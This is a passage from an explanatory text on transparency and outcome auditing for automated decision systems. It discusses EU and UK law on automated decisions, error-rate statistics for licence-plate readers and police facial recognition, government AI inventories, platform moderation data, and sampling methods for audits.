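In February 2025, the CJEU explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what people are entitled to learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that requirement. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, as the good letter does for Ruiz.

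The July 2026 amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission had separately proposed in November 2025 to let companies rely on that article's contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

Britain has changed its version of the GDPR more substantially. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has, since February 2026, given companies more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such a decision and let them contest it.

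| Place | When the main rights apply | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| California | The software replaces human decision-making | Can take the place of an opt-out |
| EU | The decision rests solely on automated processing and has significant effects | A right where the decision relies on a contract or consent |
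| UK | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | A right on request |

Outside Colorado, a company can therefore avoid most of these duties by having a person make the first decision. That is good if the person really decides, but if they only click "confirm", the applicant may have to challenge the company's account of a procedure the applicant has never seen.

### Trade secrets and gaming

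Businesses object that explanations reveal how their software works. Crenshaw argues that disclosed scores could help people reconstruct a model, which would harm the company that built it and make fraud easier. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose the kinds of data behind a score but keep the score itself private.

The risk is real for simple models. If two applicants are identical except for one late payment, comparing their scores shows how many points a late payment takes off, and enough such comparisons would reveal the whole points table. A single applicant learns much less from one score. But without her score, Ruiz could not tell that she was seven points short or that the court record made the difference.

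Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so. Reviewers must know the main factors behind an output, but the company need not disclose source code or the model's internal settings. The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. This is better because in Colorado the company judges its own claim unless the attorney general investigates.

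Whether an explanation helps people game a system depends on the factors it reveals. If applicants learn that late payments lower their scores and start paying on time, landlords benefit. But applicants who learn that the software favors a certain phrase in a cover letter will all use it, and the phrase will no longer help tell them apart. The problem is hardest in fraud detection, because telling a scammer which detail raised an alert shows them what to change. Colorado excludes fraud prevention from its definition of covered decisions, which makes sense, though a company might be tempted to describe ordinary screening as fraud prevention.

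### What appeal figures show

Companies and their critics both cite appeal results as evidence of how accurate decisions are. Some of the largest published figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. These plans often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million decisions on approval requests in 2024. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of the requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The totals do not separate refusals that involved software from those that did not.

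People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, so the refusals they contest are not typical, and the reversals do not show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Some reversals also come after the insurer receives new documents, which may mean that the problem was a poor request form rather than poor judgement.

If *q* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, then *qr* is the share of refusals proven wrong, counting every reversal as an error. Here that is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9%. Nobody has checked the 88.5% of refusals that were not appealed, so from the appeal figures alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all were wrong. The figures do show that insurers refused or delayed care in roughly 380,000 cases where they later reversed the decision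 at least in part.

A falling reversal rate doesn't by itself show that an insurer's decisions have improved. If the insurer made appeals easier, it would probably receive more weak ones and reverse a smaller share. The rate might also fall if the insurer made appeals harder and discouraged sick people with good cases.

To estimate the error rate, someone has to examine refusals that nobody contested. Suppose independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 400 of these and found that 80, or 20%, were wrong. Applying that rate to all uncontested refusals and adding the proven errors would put the overall error rate at about 27%, and most of the people wrongly refused would never have appealed.

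## Publishing what automated enforcement does

An appeal corrects one decision. Anyone who wants to know how often a system goes wrong needs figures for all its decisions, and usually only the organisation that runs the system has them.

### Seven figures

Suppose a city's police publish these figures on their licence-plate readers for the first three months of 2027:

| Figure | Entry |
|---|---|
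| Plates scanned | 4,000,000 |
| Alerts | 1,300 |
| Alerts rejected by people | 990, plus 60 that nobody answered |
| Actions taken | 250 stops, 30 of them with guns drawn |
| Results | 230 stolen cars recovered; 110 arrests; 80 people charged |
| Errors found | 20 drivers stopped in cars that were not stolen |
| Complaints upheld | 4 of 9 |

Readers need the number of scans to see that the police recorded about 17,000 plates for every car they recovered, and to work out how often the cameras misread a plate.

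Leaving out the alerts and rejections would make the software look far better than it is. Readers would see 250 stops and 230 recovered cars, a success rate of 92%, and would not learn that staff had rejected three-quarters of the alerts. A council looking for savings might then cut the staff who check them. The 60 unanswered alerts need an entry separate from the rejections because nobody judged them to be wrong.

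A report that counts only alerts leaves out what happened to people afterwards. A count of stops is also too vague if it puts a two-minute conversation in the same category as an arrest at gunpoint. The police should report the results of arrests, since an arrest may not lead to a charge. They should also separate arrests for the crime behind the alert from arrests for something they found by chance during the stop, since they would find some drugs and unpaid fines even by stopping cars at random.

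The number of errors the police find depends on how hard they look, so they should say how they looked. Complaints can reveal mistakes that the police missed or do not regard as mistakes. A report should give both the number of complaints received and the number upheld, because otherwise a department that rejected all 200 complaints against it would look the same as one that received none.

### Roseville's 1,427 alerts

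Roseville, a city in northern California, uses plate readers made by Flock Safety, one of the main American suppliers. The Roseville Police Department has published what happened to 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and matched it correctly in the other 416. The department says no misread led to a stop or an arrest.

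The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), which draws on police records obtained by Business Insider. The software repeatedly flagged one innocent driver because it read a 9 as an 8, according to Carscoops' *This California City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026).

Roseville requires these checks before a stop:

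1. A dispatcher compares the photograph of the plate with the number on the list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera saw the car.
4. An officer reads the physical plate and confirms that it matches.
5. The officer reads the number aloud to the dispatcher.
6. Officers may stop the car only once the department has confirmed an active criminal violation connected with it.

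San Francisco police made the second check before they stopped Denise Green, but it did not help because they asked about the wrong plate number. Roseville has the dispatcher read the plate first, and then the officer in the street.

Zero wrongful stops is a good result, but it is the department's own count and cannot prove that the checks never fail. If one misread in 400 led to a wrongful stop, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 1,011 misreads.

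Each of the 416 correct matches means that the software read the plate properly and the number was on the list, but the list may be out of date. 404 Media reports that an inspector general's audit in Los Angeles found 161 alerts in two months where the plate matched but the car was not stolen. Roseville gives an example of a successful alert, in which officers found a wanted person outside a business the person had just stolen from. But its figures do not include how many of the 416 matches led to a stop, an arrest or a recovered car.

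They also don't include the wanted cars that the readers missed. Techdirt reports that the cameras failed to help in at least two cases involving suspects' cars, and that a Flock product manager wrote to the police that it "pains me to no end that we are missing reads for you".

Flock replied that Roseville had asked for an unusual installation. The cameras photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid capturing faces, and they stand higher and further from the traffic than Flock recommends. Some of the hardware was also old. Flock said performance had since improved significantly, but the police disputed this. The placement may well explain many of the misreads, and if so, Roseville's effort to protect privacy made the alerts less accurate. A city council choosing between camera positions needs local figures to weigh privacy against accuracy, because a supplier's tests in good conditions cannot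 provide them.

Outsiders also count errors and misuse. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against plate readers, lists 279 incidents across the United States in its *Database of ALPR abuse* (2026). The database can include cases that a police department would rather not publicise, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without the number of alerts and stops.

### How 96% and 71% can both be true

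Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. That percentage and Roseville's measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

A standard California plate has seven characters, and the software must get all of them right. If it reads each character correctly 96% of the time and errors are independent, it reads 0.96⁷, or about 75%, of plates correctly. Suppose the cameras scan a million plates, 100 of them on a wanted list, and one misread in 1,000 matches a plate on that list. The cameras raise true alerts for about 75 of the wanted plates. They also misread about 250,000 plates, which produces about 250 false alerts. So about 77% of the alerts (250 of 325) are false.

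The earlier formula for precision applies with *r* = *a*⁷ and *f* = (1 − *a*⁷)*h*, where *a* is the share of characters read correctly and *h* is the chance that a misread matches the list.

| Characters read correctly | Plates read correctly | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 60% | 60 | 398 | 87% |
| 96% | 75% | 75 | 250 | 77% |
| 99% | 93% | 93 | 68 | 42% |
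| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99 | 7 | 7% |

Flock has at various times claimed accuracy of between 93% and 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The share of false alerts depends heavily on whether such a figure refers to characters or whole plates. In this example, 42% of alerts are false if the cameras read 99% of characters correctly, compared with 9% if they read 99% of whole plates correctly.

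Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because mud or a blurred photograph can spoil several characters at once. In the extreme case, the software reads either every character on a plate correctly or none of them, so reading 96% of characters correctly would mean reading 96% of plates correctly. The cameras would then produce 96 true alerts and 40 false ones, so 29% of alerts would be false. Real cameras probably fall between this case and full independence.

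The example shows that both figures can be right, but not how well Roseville's cameras read plates, because the city has not published the number of scans. If one misread in 1,000 matches the list, 1,011 false alerts imply about a million misreads. That is a quarter of all plates scanned if the total was 4 million, but only one in 40 if it was 40 million.

In Techdirt's headline, the 71% is the share of all plates that the cameras misread, and in Jalopnik's, the remaining 29% is the share they read correctly. The police count supports neither claim, because it covers only plates that raised an alert. In the invented example, the cameras read three in four plates correctly even though three in four alerts are false.

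### One error rate for very different results

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025. The force called this an "exceptionally low false alert rate of just 0.0003%". It said officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly matched, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

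The rate is so low mainly because the force divided the false alerts by everyone who walked past. By that measure, a camera that never raised an alert would be perfect. Other British forces have reported almost the same rate with very different results:

| Police force | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 |
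| Metropolitan Police, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 |
| Greater Manchester Police, October 2025 to 2 July 2026 | 678,000 | 2 | 0.0003% | 76 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0 |

Big Brother Watch (2026) points out in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that the British Transport Police's system had raised one alert by June 2026, and it was wrong. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without any arrests directly from the technology. Dividing errors by faces scanned makes this trial look as accurate as the Metropolitan Police's operations, although its only alert up to June was wrong.

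For the Metropolitan Police, dividing false alerts by all alerts still gives a good result. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, so no more than about 1% of them were false. There were probably many more alerts. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) reads the annual report as showing that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the watchlist because they were under court restrictions, and the police used the alerts to check that they were complying. People in that group may have to answer an officer's questions even if they have done nothing wrong, which is a reason to publish why people were on the list as well as how many alerts were correct.

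Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about 1% of the time if that share was 40%, and about 17% of the time if it was 60%. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the software confuses people who look alike. The force should publish its estimates of the make-up of both groups along with the false alerts, so that others can check its conclusion.

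In *Live Facial Recognition in London*, Garbett (2026) criticises the force for not publishing the true cost of its deployments. Garbett, a London Assembly member, opposes the technology, but supporters also need the cost to compare the cameras with other ways of finding wanted people.

The Metropolitan Police told the civil-liberties group Statewatch that its next annual report would appear "around October 2026" and include the Croydon pilot, which used cameras fixed to lampposts. Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that the force had publicised the pilot's results without releasing the full evaluation. The force then cited those results when it announced plans for cameras in the West End. The force's statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts "last year" and more than 2,100 arrests in total. The counts of 10 and 12 cover different periods,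 so they do not show whether errors are rising.

Scattered figures like these are hard to reconcile. Statewatch also cites 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. That seems doubtful next to the 173 arrests made in Croydon alone over six months, but outsiders cannot tell whether one figure is wrong or the two measure different things.

### A register for each day's cameras

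Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is a better model. For every deployment, it lists the place, date and hours, the size of the watchlist, the faces seen, the alerts and what the police did. It also separates alerts that officers confirmed as true or false from those they could not confirm.

Anyone can add up the register's entries. In 56 deployments from October 2025 to 2 July 2026, the cameras scanned about 678,000 faces and raised 263 alerts. The force classed 261 as true, though officers had not confirmed 11 of these. The alerts led to 76 arrests and 121 other outcomes, and police took no action in 59 cases. The register does not include the reasons officers so often took no action after a correct match. Perhaps some people were complying with court orders and others should no longer have been on the watchlist.

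Publishing counts alongside rates also lets readers catch mistakes in the report itself. On 7 November 2025, the cameras scanned 26,983 faces and raised one false alert. The force recorded a false alert rate of 0.039, but one in 26,983 is 0.0037%, about a tenth of that. For the Manchester Marathon in April 2026, it recorded 0.0016 for one false alert among 59,774 faces, which is the correct percentage apart from rounding.

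The watchlist grew from 2,850 people at the first deployment to more than 13,800 in the spring, and was down to 9,920 in July. Its size matters because each added face is another that the software could wrongly match to a passer-by. The register covers most of the sequence but not the last part, as it has no entries for complaints, later charges or the ethnicity of the people flagged.

### Oakland's million alerts

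Roseville and Manchester had few enough alerts for staff to look at each one. Oakland, California, had 1.09 million from its Flock cameras in 2025, or about two a minute, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, which cites the police department's annual report. More than 620,000 were for stolen cars or plates. Officers left some stolen-car alerts switched off because they did not have the staff to respond.

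Each alert records one sighting, so a stolen car that passes twenty cameras may raise twenty alerts, and a million alerts does not mean a million wanted cars. Bryan Culbertson, a critic of the programme, argued that only about 3,000 cars had been stolen in the period. If those cars accounted for all 620,000 alerts, each would have raised an average of more than 200. The real number per car is probably lower, because cars stolen in other cities also drive through Oakland and some alerts must be misreads.

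The police could resolve this by publishing how many different plates triggered the alerts and how many alerts someone looked at. They should also say which kinds of alert were switched off and when. Otherwise, if officers turned off more alerts and the total fell by half next year, residents might think that car theft had fallen or that the cameras had become more accurate.

### Lists of tools

Some governments publish a list of the AI systems they use instead of figures on what the systems do. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration agencies, listed 158 active uses in December 2024, up from 67 in its 2023 list. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* welcomes the improvement and finds the inventory ahead of other departments'.

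A list is useful because people cannot ask about a system they have never heard of, but the list can be incomplete. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, Mackler (2026) found from records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. The department decides for itself which tools are too sensitive to disclose.

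The department also classed only 39 of its 158 uses as affecting people's rights or safety. White House guidance required it to explain the risks of uses in this category. Just Security found that the department often left a tool out of the category because an employee reviewed its output. One such tool picks out people, animals and vehicles at the border so agents can find and detain people. The department therefore had to disclose less because of human review, though it published no evidence that the reviewers caught mistakes.

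The department gave the same paragraph for a third of the uses that it did class as affecting rights or safety, stating that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that details "may be law enforcement sensitive". Other entries were more detailed. In the one for ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases, the department acknowledged that the tool might give high scores to people who were unlikely to do so. But the inventory did not include how many people received high scores or how many of them absconded.

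Those figures would have been especially useful for this tool. Mackler explains that the score took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring someone. Closer monitoring could raise a person's score, which could then justify even closer monitoring. Outsiders could look for this effect if ICE published how many people moved up and down between levels of monitoring each year, and why.

The British government plans a public registry of AI used by police, which would include the steps forces have taken to make sure each tool is reliable. Statewatch reported in 2026 that no further details had emerged. If the registry omits alerts, actions and errors, it will share the main weakness of the American inventory.

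### The EU's database of platform decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires far more detail from social media companies and other platforms. When a platform removes a post or makes it less visible, or suspends an account, for breaking the rules, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule involved, any use of automation to find the content or make the decision, and the ways to contest the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also send each statement, with personal data removed, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

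Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. They compared these with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, with X the worst of the eight. The platforms had followed the database's structure only in part, and that structure did not always suit what they needed to report.

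In such a database, a platform can describe a decision as fully automated, partly automated or not automated. But "partly automated" covers both careful review and rubber-stamping, and researchers would need override rates and review times to tell them apart.

The database also contains only restrictions, so it omits posts that software scanned but did not flag and alerts that moderators dismissed. The law requires platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals separately from the database, along with indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. To find out how often a particular kind of automated removal proves wrong, a reader has to combine these sources, which may categorize decisions differently.

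Even so, with one entry per decision, researchers can run checks that a yearly total doesn't allow, such as looking for a sudden rise in removals on a single day or for thousands of different posts given the same vague reason.

### Account bans by AI companies

AI companies also enforce their rules on users, mainly by closing accounts. Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. OpenAI's reports on malicious uses of its models mostly describe selected operations it has shut down, such as scams and covert propaganda campaigns. These case studies help other companies recognise the same attackers, but they cannot show how many innocent users lost their accounts.

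Totals can hide this too. Suppose a company bans a million accounts in six months, receives 40,000 appeals and restores 2,000 accounts. It could correctly report that 5% of appeals succeeded or that it reversed 0.2% of its bans, but either figure could mislead. Suppose 990,000 of the accounts were fakes that spammers had created in bulk, few of whose owners would appeal, and the other 10,000 belonged to established users, some of whom depend on the service for work. If 1,500 of the restored accounts were theirs, the company wrongly banned at least 15% of those users.

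The company should therefore report bans of bulk fake accounts separately from bans of established accounts, and give the reason for each group of bans. It should also publish how many bans involved no human decision and how long successful appeals took, because someone who regains an account after two months may already have lost a client.

### What to withhold, and for how long

Police and companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A list of wanted plates would warn the people on it, and a map of cameras that often miss cars would help thieves choose a route. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) argues that agencies should err on the side of transparency, withholding information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh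 the public interest.

The seven figures mostly pass this test. A burglar gains almost nothing from learning that a city's cameras raised 1,300 alerts last winter or that staff rejected 990 of them. Greater Manchester Police also publish where and when the cameras were used, but they do so after the event, when the information no longer helps anyone avoid them.

The test also exposes weak claims of secrecy. CBP One, a phone app that people used to seek asylum appointments at the border, was one of the American systems whose risks "may be law enforcement sensitive". Critics said it often crashed and failed to recognise darker-skinned migrants. Just Security points out that the department had published a detailed privacy assessment of the app's AI only months earlier, and that explaining how to make a public app work better would be unlikely to endanger law enforcement.

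Where prompt publication would do harm, the police can delay the figures or combine them into larger totals. Suppose detectives are using plate readers to follow a gang that steals vans from one industrial estate. If the police published in June that there had been twelve alerts there in May, they could warn the gang. They could instead include the alerts in a citywide total in October and publish the local figures once the case is over.

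Publishing small numbers may also identify people, as when a report lists one arrest in a small town on a particular morning. Statisticians often withhold any count below five to prevent this. In Manchester, that would have hidden both false alerts, since they happened on different days. It is better to combine figures from several months or districts until the numbers are large enough to publish, and to include errors in the total.

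If the police publish quarterly figures three months after each quarter ends, the public won't see a fault that begins on 1 January until the end of June. The police should fix publication dates in advance, so that nobody can hold back bad figures or rush out good ones before a vote on more cameras.

Public reports should leave out some details while a system is in use, such as the exact pattern of transfers that makes a bank suspect fraud. Someone outside the organisation should still see those details and judge whether the secrecy is justified. The regulator that the British government plans for police facial recognition could do this.

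## Auditing outcomes

An organisation can publish only the mistakes it knows about. An outcome audit looks for the others, both wrongful flags and missed cases, by sampling decisions and finding out the facts behind each one.

### Six steps

Suppose a benefits agency's software flags claims as possible fraud, and the agency suspends payment on those claims while staff investigate. In one year it flags 2,000 of 100,000 claims. An auditor could proceed as follows:

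1. State a question that a count can answer, such as "How many honest claimants did the software flag, and how many frauds did it miss?"
2. Define a wrong outcome in writing before opening any files.
3. Choose a standard of truth that does not depend on the software or its data.
4. Draw random samples from both the flagged claims and the rest.
5. Compare errors across groups of claimants.
6. Report how uncertain each estimate is.

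The software's measured precision depends on what counts as a correct flag. Suppose the auditor samples 200 flagged claims and finds fraud in 80 and, in another 30, overpayments to people who misunderstood a form. Precision is 40% if only fraud justifies a flag, and 55% if any overpayment does. Either definition may be reasonable, but an agency that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the second.

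The hardest part of an audit is usually establishing the truth about each claim. The auditor cannot rely on the payroll record that led the software to flag a claim, because a mistake in that record would make the flag look right. The caseworker's original finding is not much more reliable, since the caseworker knew about the flag. It would be safer to ask the employer and have someone judge the answer without knowing whether the software had flagged the claim.

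### From a sample to an estimate

The auditor also samples 500 of the 98,000 claims that the software did not flag, and finds that five were fraudulent. Counting only fraud as a rightful flag, the results are:

| | All claims | Sample | Errors in sample | Estimated errors | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 honest claims | 1,200 wrongful flags | 1,060 to 1,340 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 500 | 5 frauds | 980 missed frauds | 320 to 2,270 |

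If many auditors drew samples like these, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true number.

The software therefore flagged about 800 frauds and missed about 980, which gives it a recall of 45%. But the estimate of missed frauds is based on only five frauds found among unflagged claims, so recall could be anywhere from 26% to 71%. If the auditor had checked four times as many unflagged claims (2,000) and found 20 frauds, the range for missed frauds would have been roughly half as wide, from about 600 to 1,510.

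An agency could make its software look good by reporting that it classified 97.8% of claims correctly, even though software that never flagged anyone would classify 98.2% correctly.

Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter most when what they are looking for is rare. If they mistake one honest claim in 200 for fraud, they will wrongly report two or three of 500 unflagged claims, which could be half of the five they reported. A second person should re-examine all five before anyone multiplies the count by 196 to estimate the total.

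The auditor can get more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the claims that the software nearly flagged. Suppose 8,000 of the unflagged claims scored just below the cut-off and 90,000 scored far below it. The auditor checks 250 from each group and finds 15 frauds in the first and one in the second. That suggests 480 missed frauds among the near misses and 360 among the others, or 840 in all. Each group needs its own calculation, because applying the combined rate of 16 frauds in 500 claims to all 98,000 would give an estimate of more than 3,100.

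### When the sample contains no errors

If an auditor checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably not zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate.

In Roseville, none of 1,011 misread plates led to a stop. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one wrongful stop for every 337 misreads. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, the city would need about 3,000 misreads without a wrongful stop.

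The rule works only if the auditor would have noticed an error. In Roseville, that depends on whether officers recorded every stop and its cause. The Roseville Police Department deletes all its plate-reader data after 60 days. This protects drivers' privacy, but an auditor who arrives later cannot compare the photographs with the plates on the list. The department could keep alert records longer and still delete all other sightings.

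To estimate how many wanted cars its cameras miss, Roseville could add the plates of 100 of its own vehicles to a test list, have staff drive them past the cameras and count the alerts.

### The Los Angeles audit

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) has plate readers in about 1,500 patrol cars, on the roofs of 140 of them, on 298 poles and on seven trailers. Inspector General Matthew Barragan, who works for the civilian commission that oversees the department, examined what the alerts led to in August and September 2025. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) gives these figures:

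| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Plates read by all cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Alerts from cameras inside patrol cars | About 50,180 |
| Different plates behind those alerts | 5,911 |
| No action recorded | 4,575 |
| Recorded action did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Plate matched but the car was not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen cars recovered without incident | 337 |
| Stops that ended in an arrest | 68, with 74 people arrested |
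| Car chases | 9 |

The rows below the first cover only the cameras inside patrol cars, which the company Axon supplies. The roof cameras also raise alerts, but their software does not record what officers did next.

Even Axon's records are poor. An officer can choose only one result from a menu, and if they choose nothing, the software enters "no action taken". The 4,575 cases may therefore include some in which officers acted but didn't record it. When several patrol cars answered the same alert, each crew could enter a different result. The three largest groups of plate matches without a recovery or arrest add up to 5,918, more than the total number of plates, so the categories either overlap or mix alerts with plates. The inspector general warned that the data could not be a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

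Press reports were much less cautious than the inspector general. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported the 161 alerts as 161 innocent people pulled over, and Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* also said the errors were discovered after traffic stops. The inspector general wrote only that officers accepted the plate matches and that "subsequent investigations determined the vehicles were not stolen". Those investigations could have been anything from a stop at gunpoint to a call to the dispatcher that settled the matter before the driver noticed.

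The true number of wrongful stops could be lower than 161, because some of those alerts may not have led to a stop, or higher, because some wrongful stops may be among the cases with no recorded action or the roof cameras' alerts. The figure of 68 stops does not resolve this, because it covers only stops that ended in an arrest. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of those 68 stops, which typically means calling for backup, drawing guns and ordering people out of the car.

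Barragan's staff watched body-camera recordings of the stops that led to arrests. If they had also looked for recordings of the 161 cases, they might have learned how many innocent drivers the officers stopped and how many of those drivers faced drawn guns.

Straight Arrow News also reported a 32.3% error rate. It divided 161 by the sum of 161 and 337, leaving out thousands of other alerts whose results were unknown. It blamed Flock for the errors, although the alerts came from Axon's cameras. An auditor could estimate a real error rate by taking a random sample of 400 of the 4,575 plates without a recorded action and asking the agencies that listed them whether each car was still wanted when the alert came.

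### A correct plate on an outdated list

Reading the whole plate would have prevented Denise Green's stop, but it could not have exposed the mistake behind the 161 Los Angeles alerts, because that mistake was in the list the plate was matched against. Officers there had already accepted the match, and looking again would only have confirmed it.

Records can stay on these lists for a long time. A car remains on the California Department of Justice's statewide list until someone finds it and the agency that reported it removes the entry. The LAPD can remove only its own entries. Entries by the county sheriff have no expiry date, but plates that the LAPD adds manually to its own local list expire after three days. In its response to the audit, quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD blamed the errors on delays by other agencies or owners in clearing a plate.

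An officer who looks up the plate in the state database before a stop may find only the same outdated entry. Calling the agency that reported the theft, as Roseville requires, is a better check, but it fails if the owner found the car and never told that agency. Roseville also sets a 30-day expiry on plates its own staff add to its database. An expiry date removes forgotten entries automatically, but it also removes entries for cars that are still missing, so the agency should have to renew those.

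An audit can trace the delays directly. For each of the 161 cars, the auditor would find out when the owner or the police recovered it, when someone told the agency that had listed it, and when that agency removed the entry. If most of the delay came before anyone told the agency, the agency should remind owners to report recoveries. If most came afterwards, it needs to remove entries faster.

### The contract that lapsed

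The inspector general published the audit on 10 July 2026. The next day the LAPD announced that it had stopped working with Flock, which supplied 138 of its pole cameras, and that their three-year contract had expired. On 14 July the police commission approved the audit's recommendations, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The recommendations were to suspend new cameras and contracts until the public had been heard and the city had reassessed its suppliers, audit officers' access to the data every year, and record in a standard way every stop that begins with an alert.

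Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, attributed the city's decision to drop Flock to concerns about data, privacy, security and sharing, rather than to the 161 alerts. The inspector general had found that Flock's 2023 agreement let the company use recordings for any purpose, and that no written agreement covered the Axon data that officers searched through Flock's software. Replacing Flock would not have prevented the false alerts, because an outdated list causes the same errors with any company's cameras.

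In October the city council narrowly approved a three-month trial of Axon cameras on street lights in the west San Fernando Valley. Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez had wanted another police commission review and an independent audit of how police had used license plate data. MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) reports that his motion got nine of the ten votes it needed. Councilman John Lee, who supported the trial, asked the commission to audit its results, including privacy, security and who can see the data. That audit should also count wrongful stops, because the commission is supposed to review the findings before the trial expands.

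### Comparing groups

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 benefit claims came from people born abroad. The software flagged 800 of those claims (4%) and 1,200 of the other 80,000 (1.5%). In the auditor's sample of flagged claimants, 56 of the 80 born abroad were honest (70%), compared with 64 of the other 120 (53%).

The gap of 17 percentage points has a 95% range of about 3 to 30, so it is unlikely to be due to chance but could be small. If these shares hold for all the flags, about 560 flags on people born abroad and 640 on everyone else were wrongful. Nearly all claimants are honest, so an honest claimant born abroad was about three and a half times as likely as other honest claimants to lose payments because of a wrongful flag.

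American employers often use a simpler comparison called the impact ratio, which New York City's hiring-audit law also uses. It divides the share of one group that gets a favourable result by the same share for the most successful group. US employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

The hiring software in the earlier example rejects 500 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified women, so it accepts 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. It would just pass, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100,000 tries. An employer that accepts ten of 20 men and eight of 20 women has the same ratio, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. An auditor therefore needs the counts as well as the ratio.

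The ratio is particularly misleading when the harm is rare. In the benefits case, 96% of claimants born abroad and 98.5% of the others were not flagged, which gives a reassuring ratio of 0.97. But the software flagged 4% of claimants born abroad and 1.5% of the others, so those born abroad were about 2.7 times as likely to be flagged.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about how to compare groups began in 2016 over COMPAS, a Northpointe program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to score how likely defendants were to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people for two years after they were scored. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

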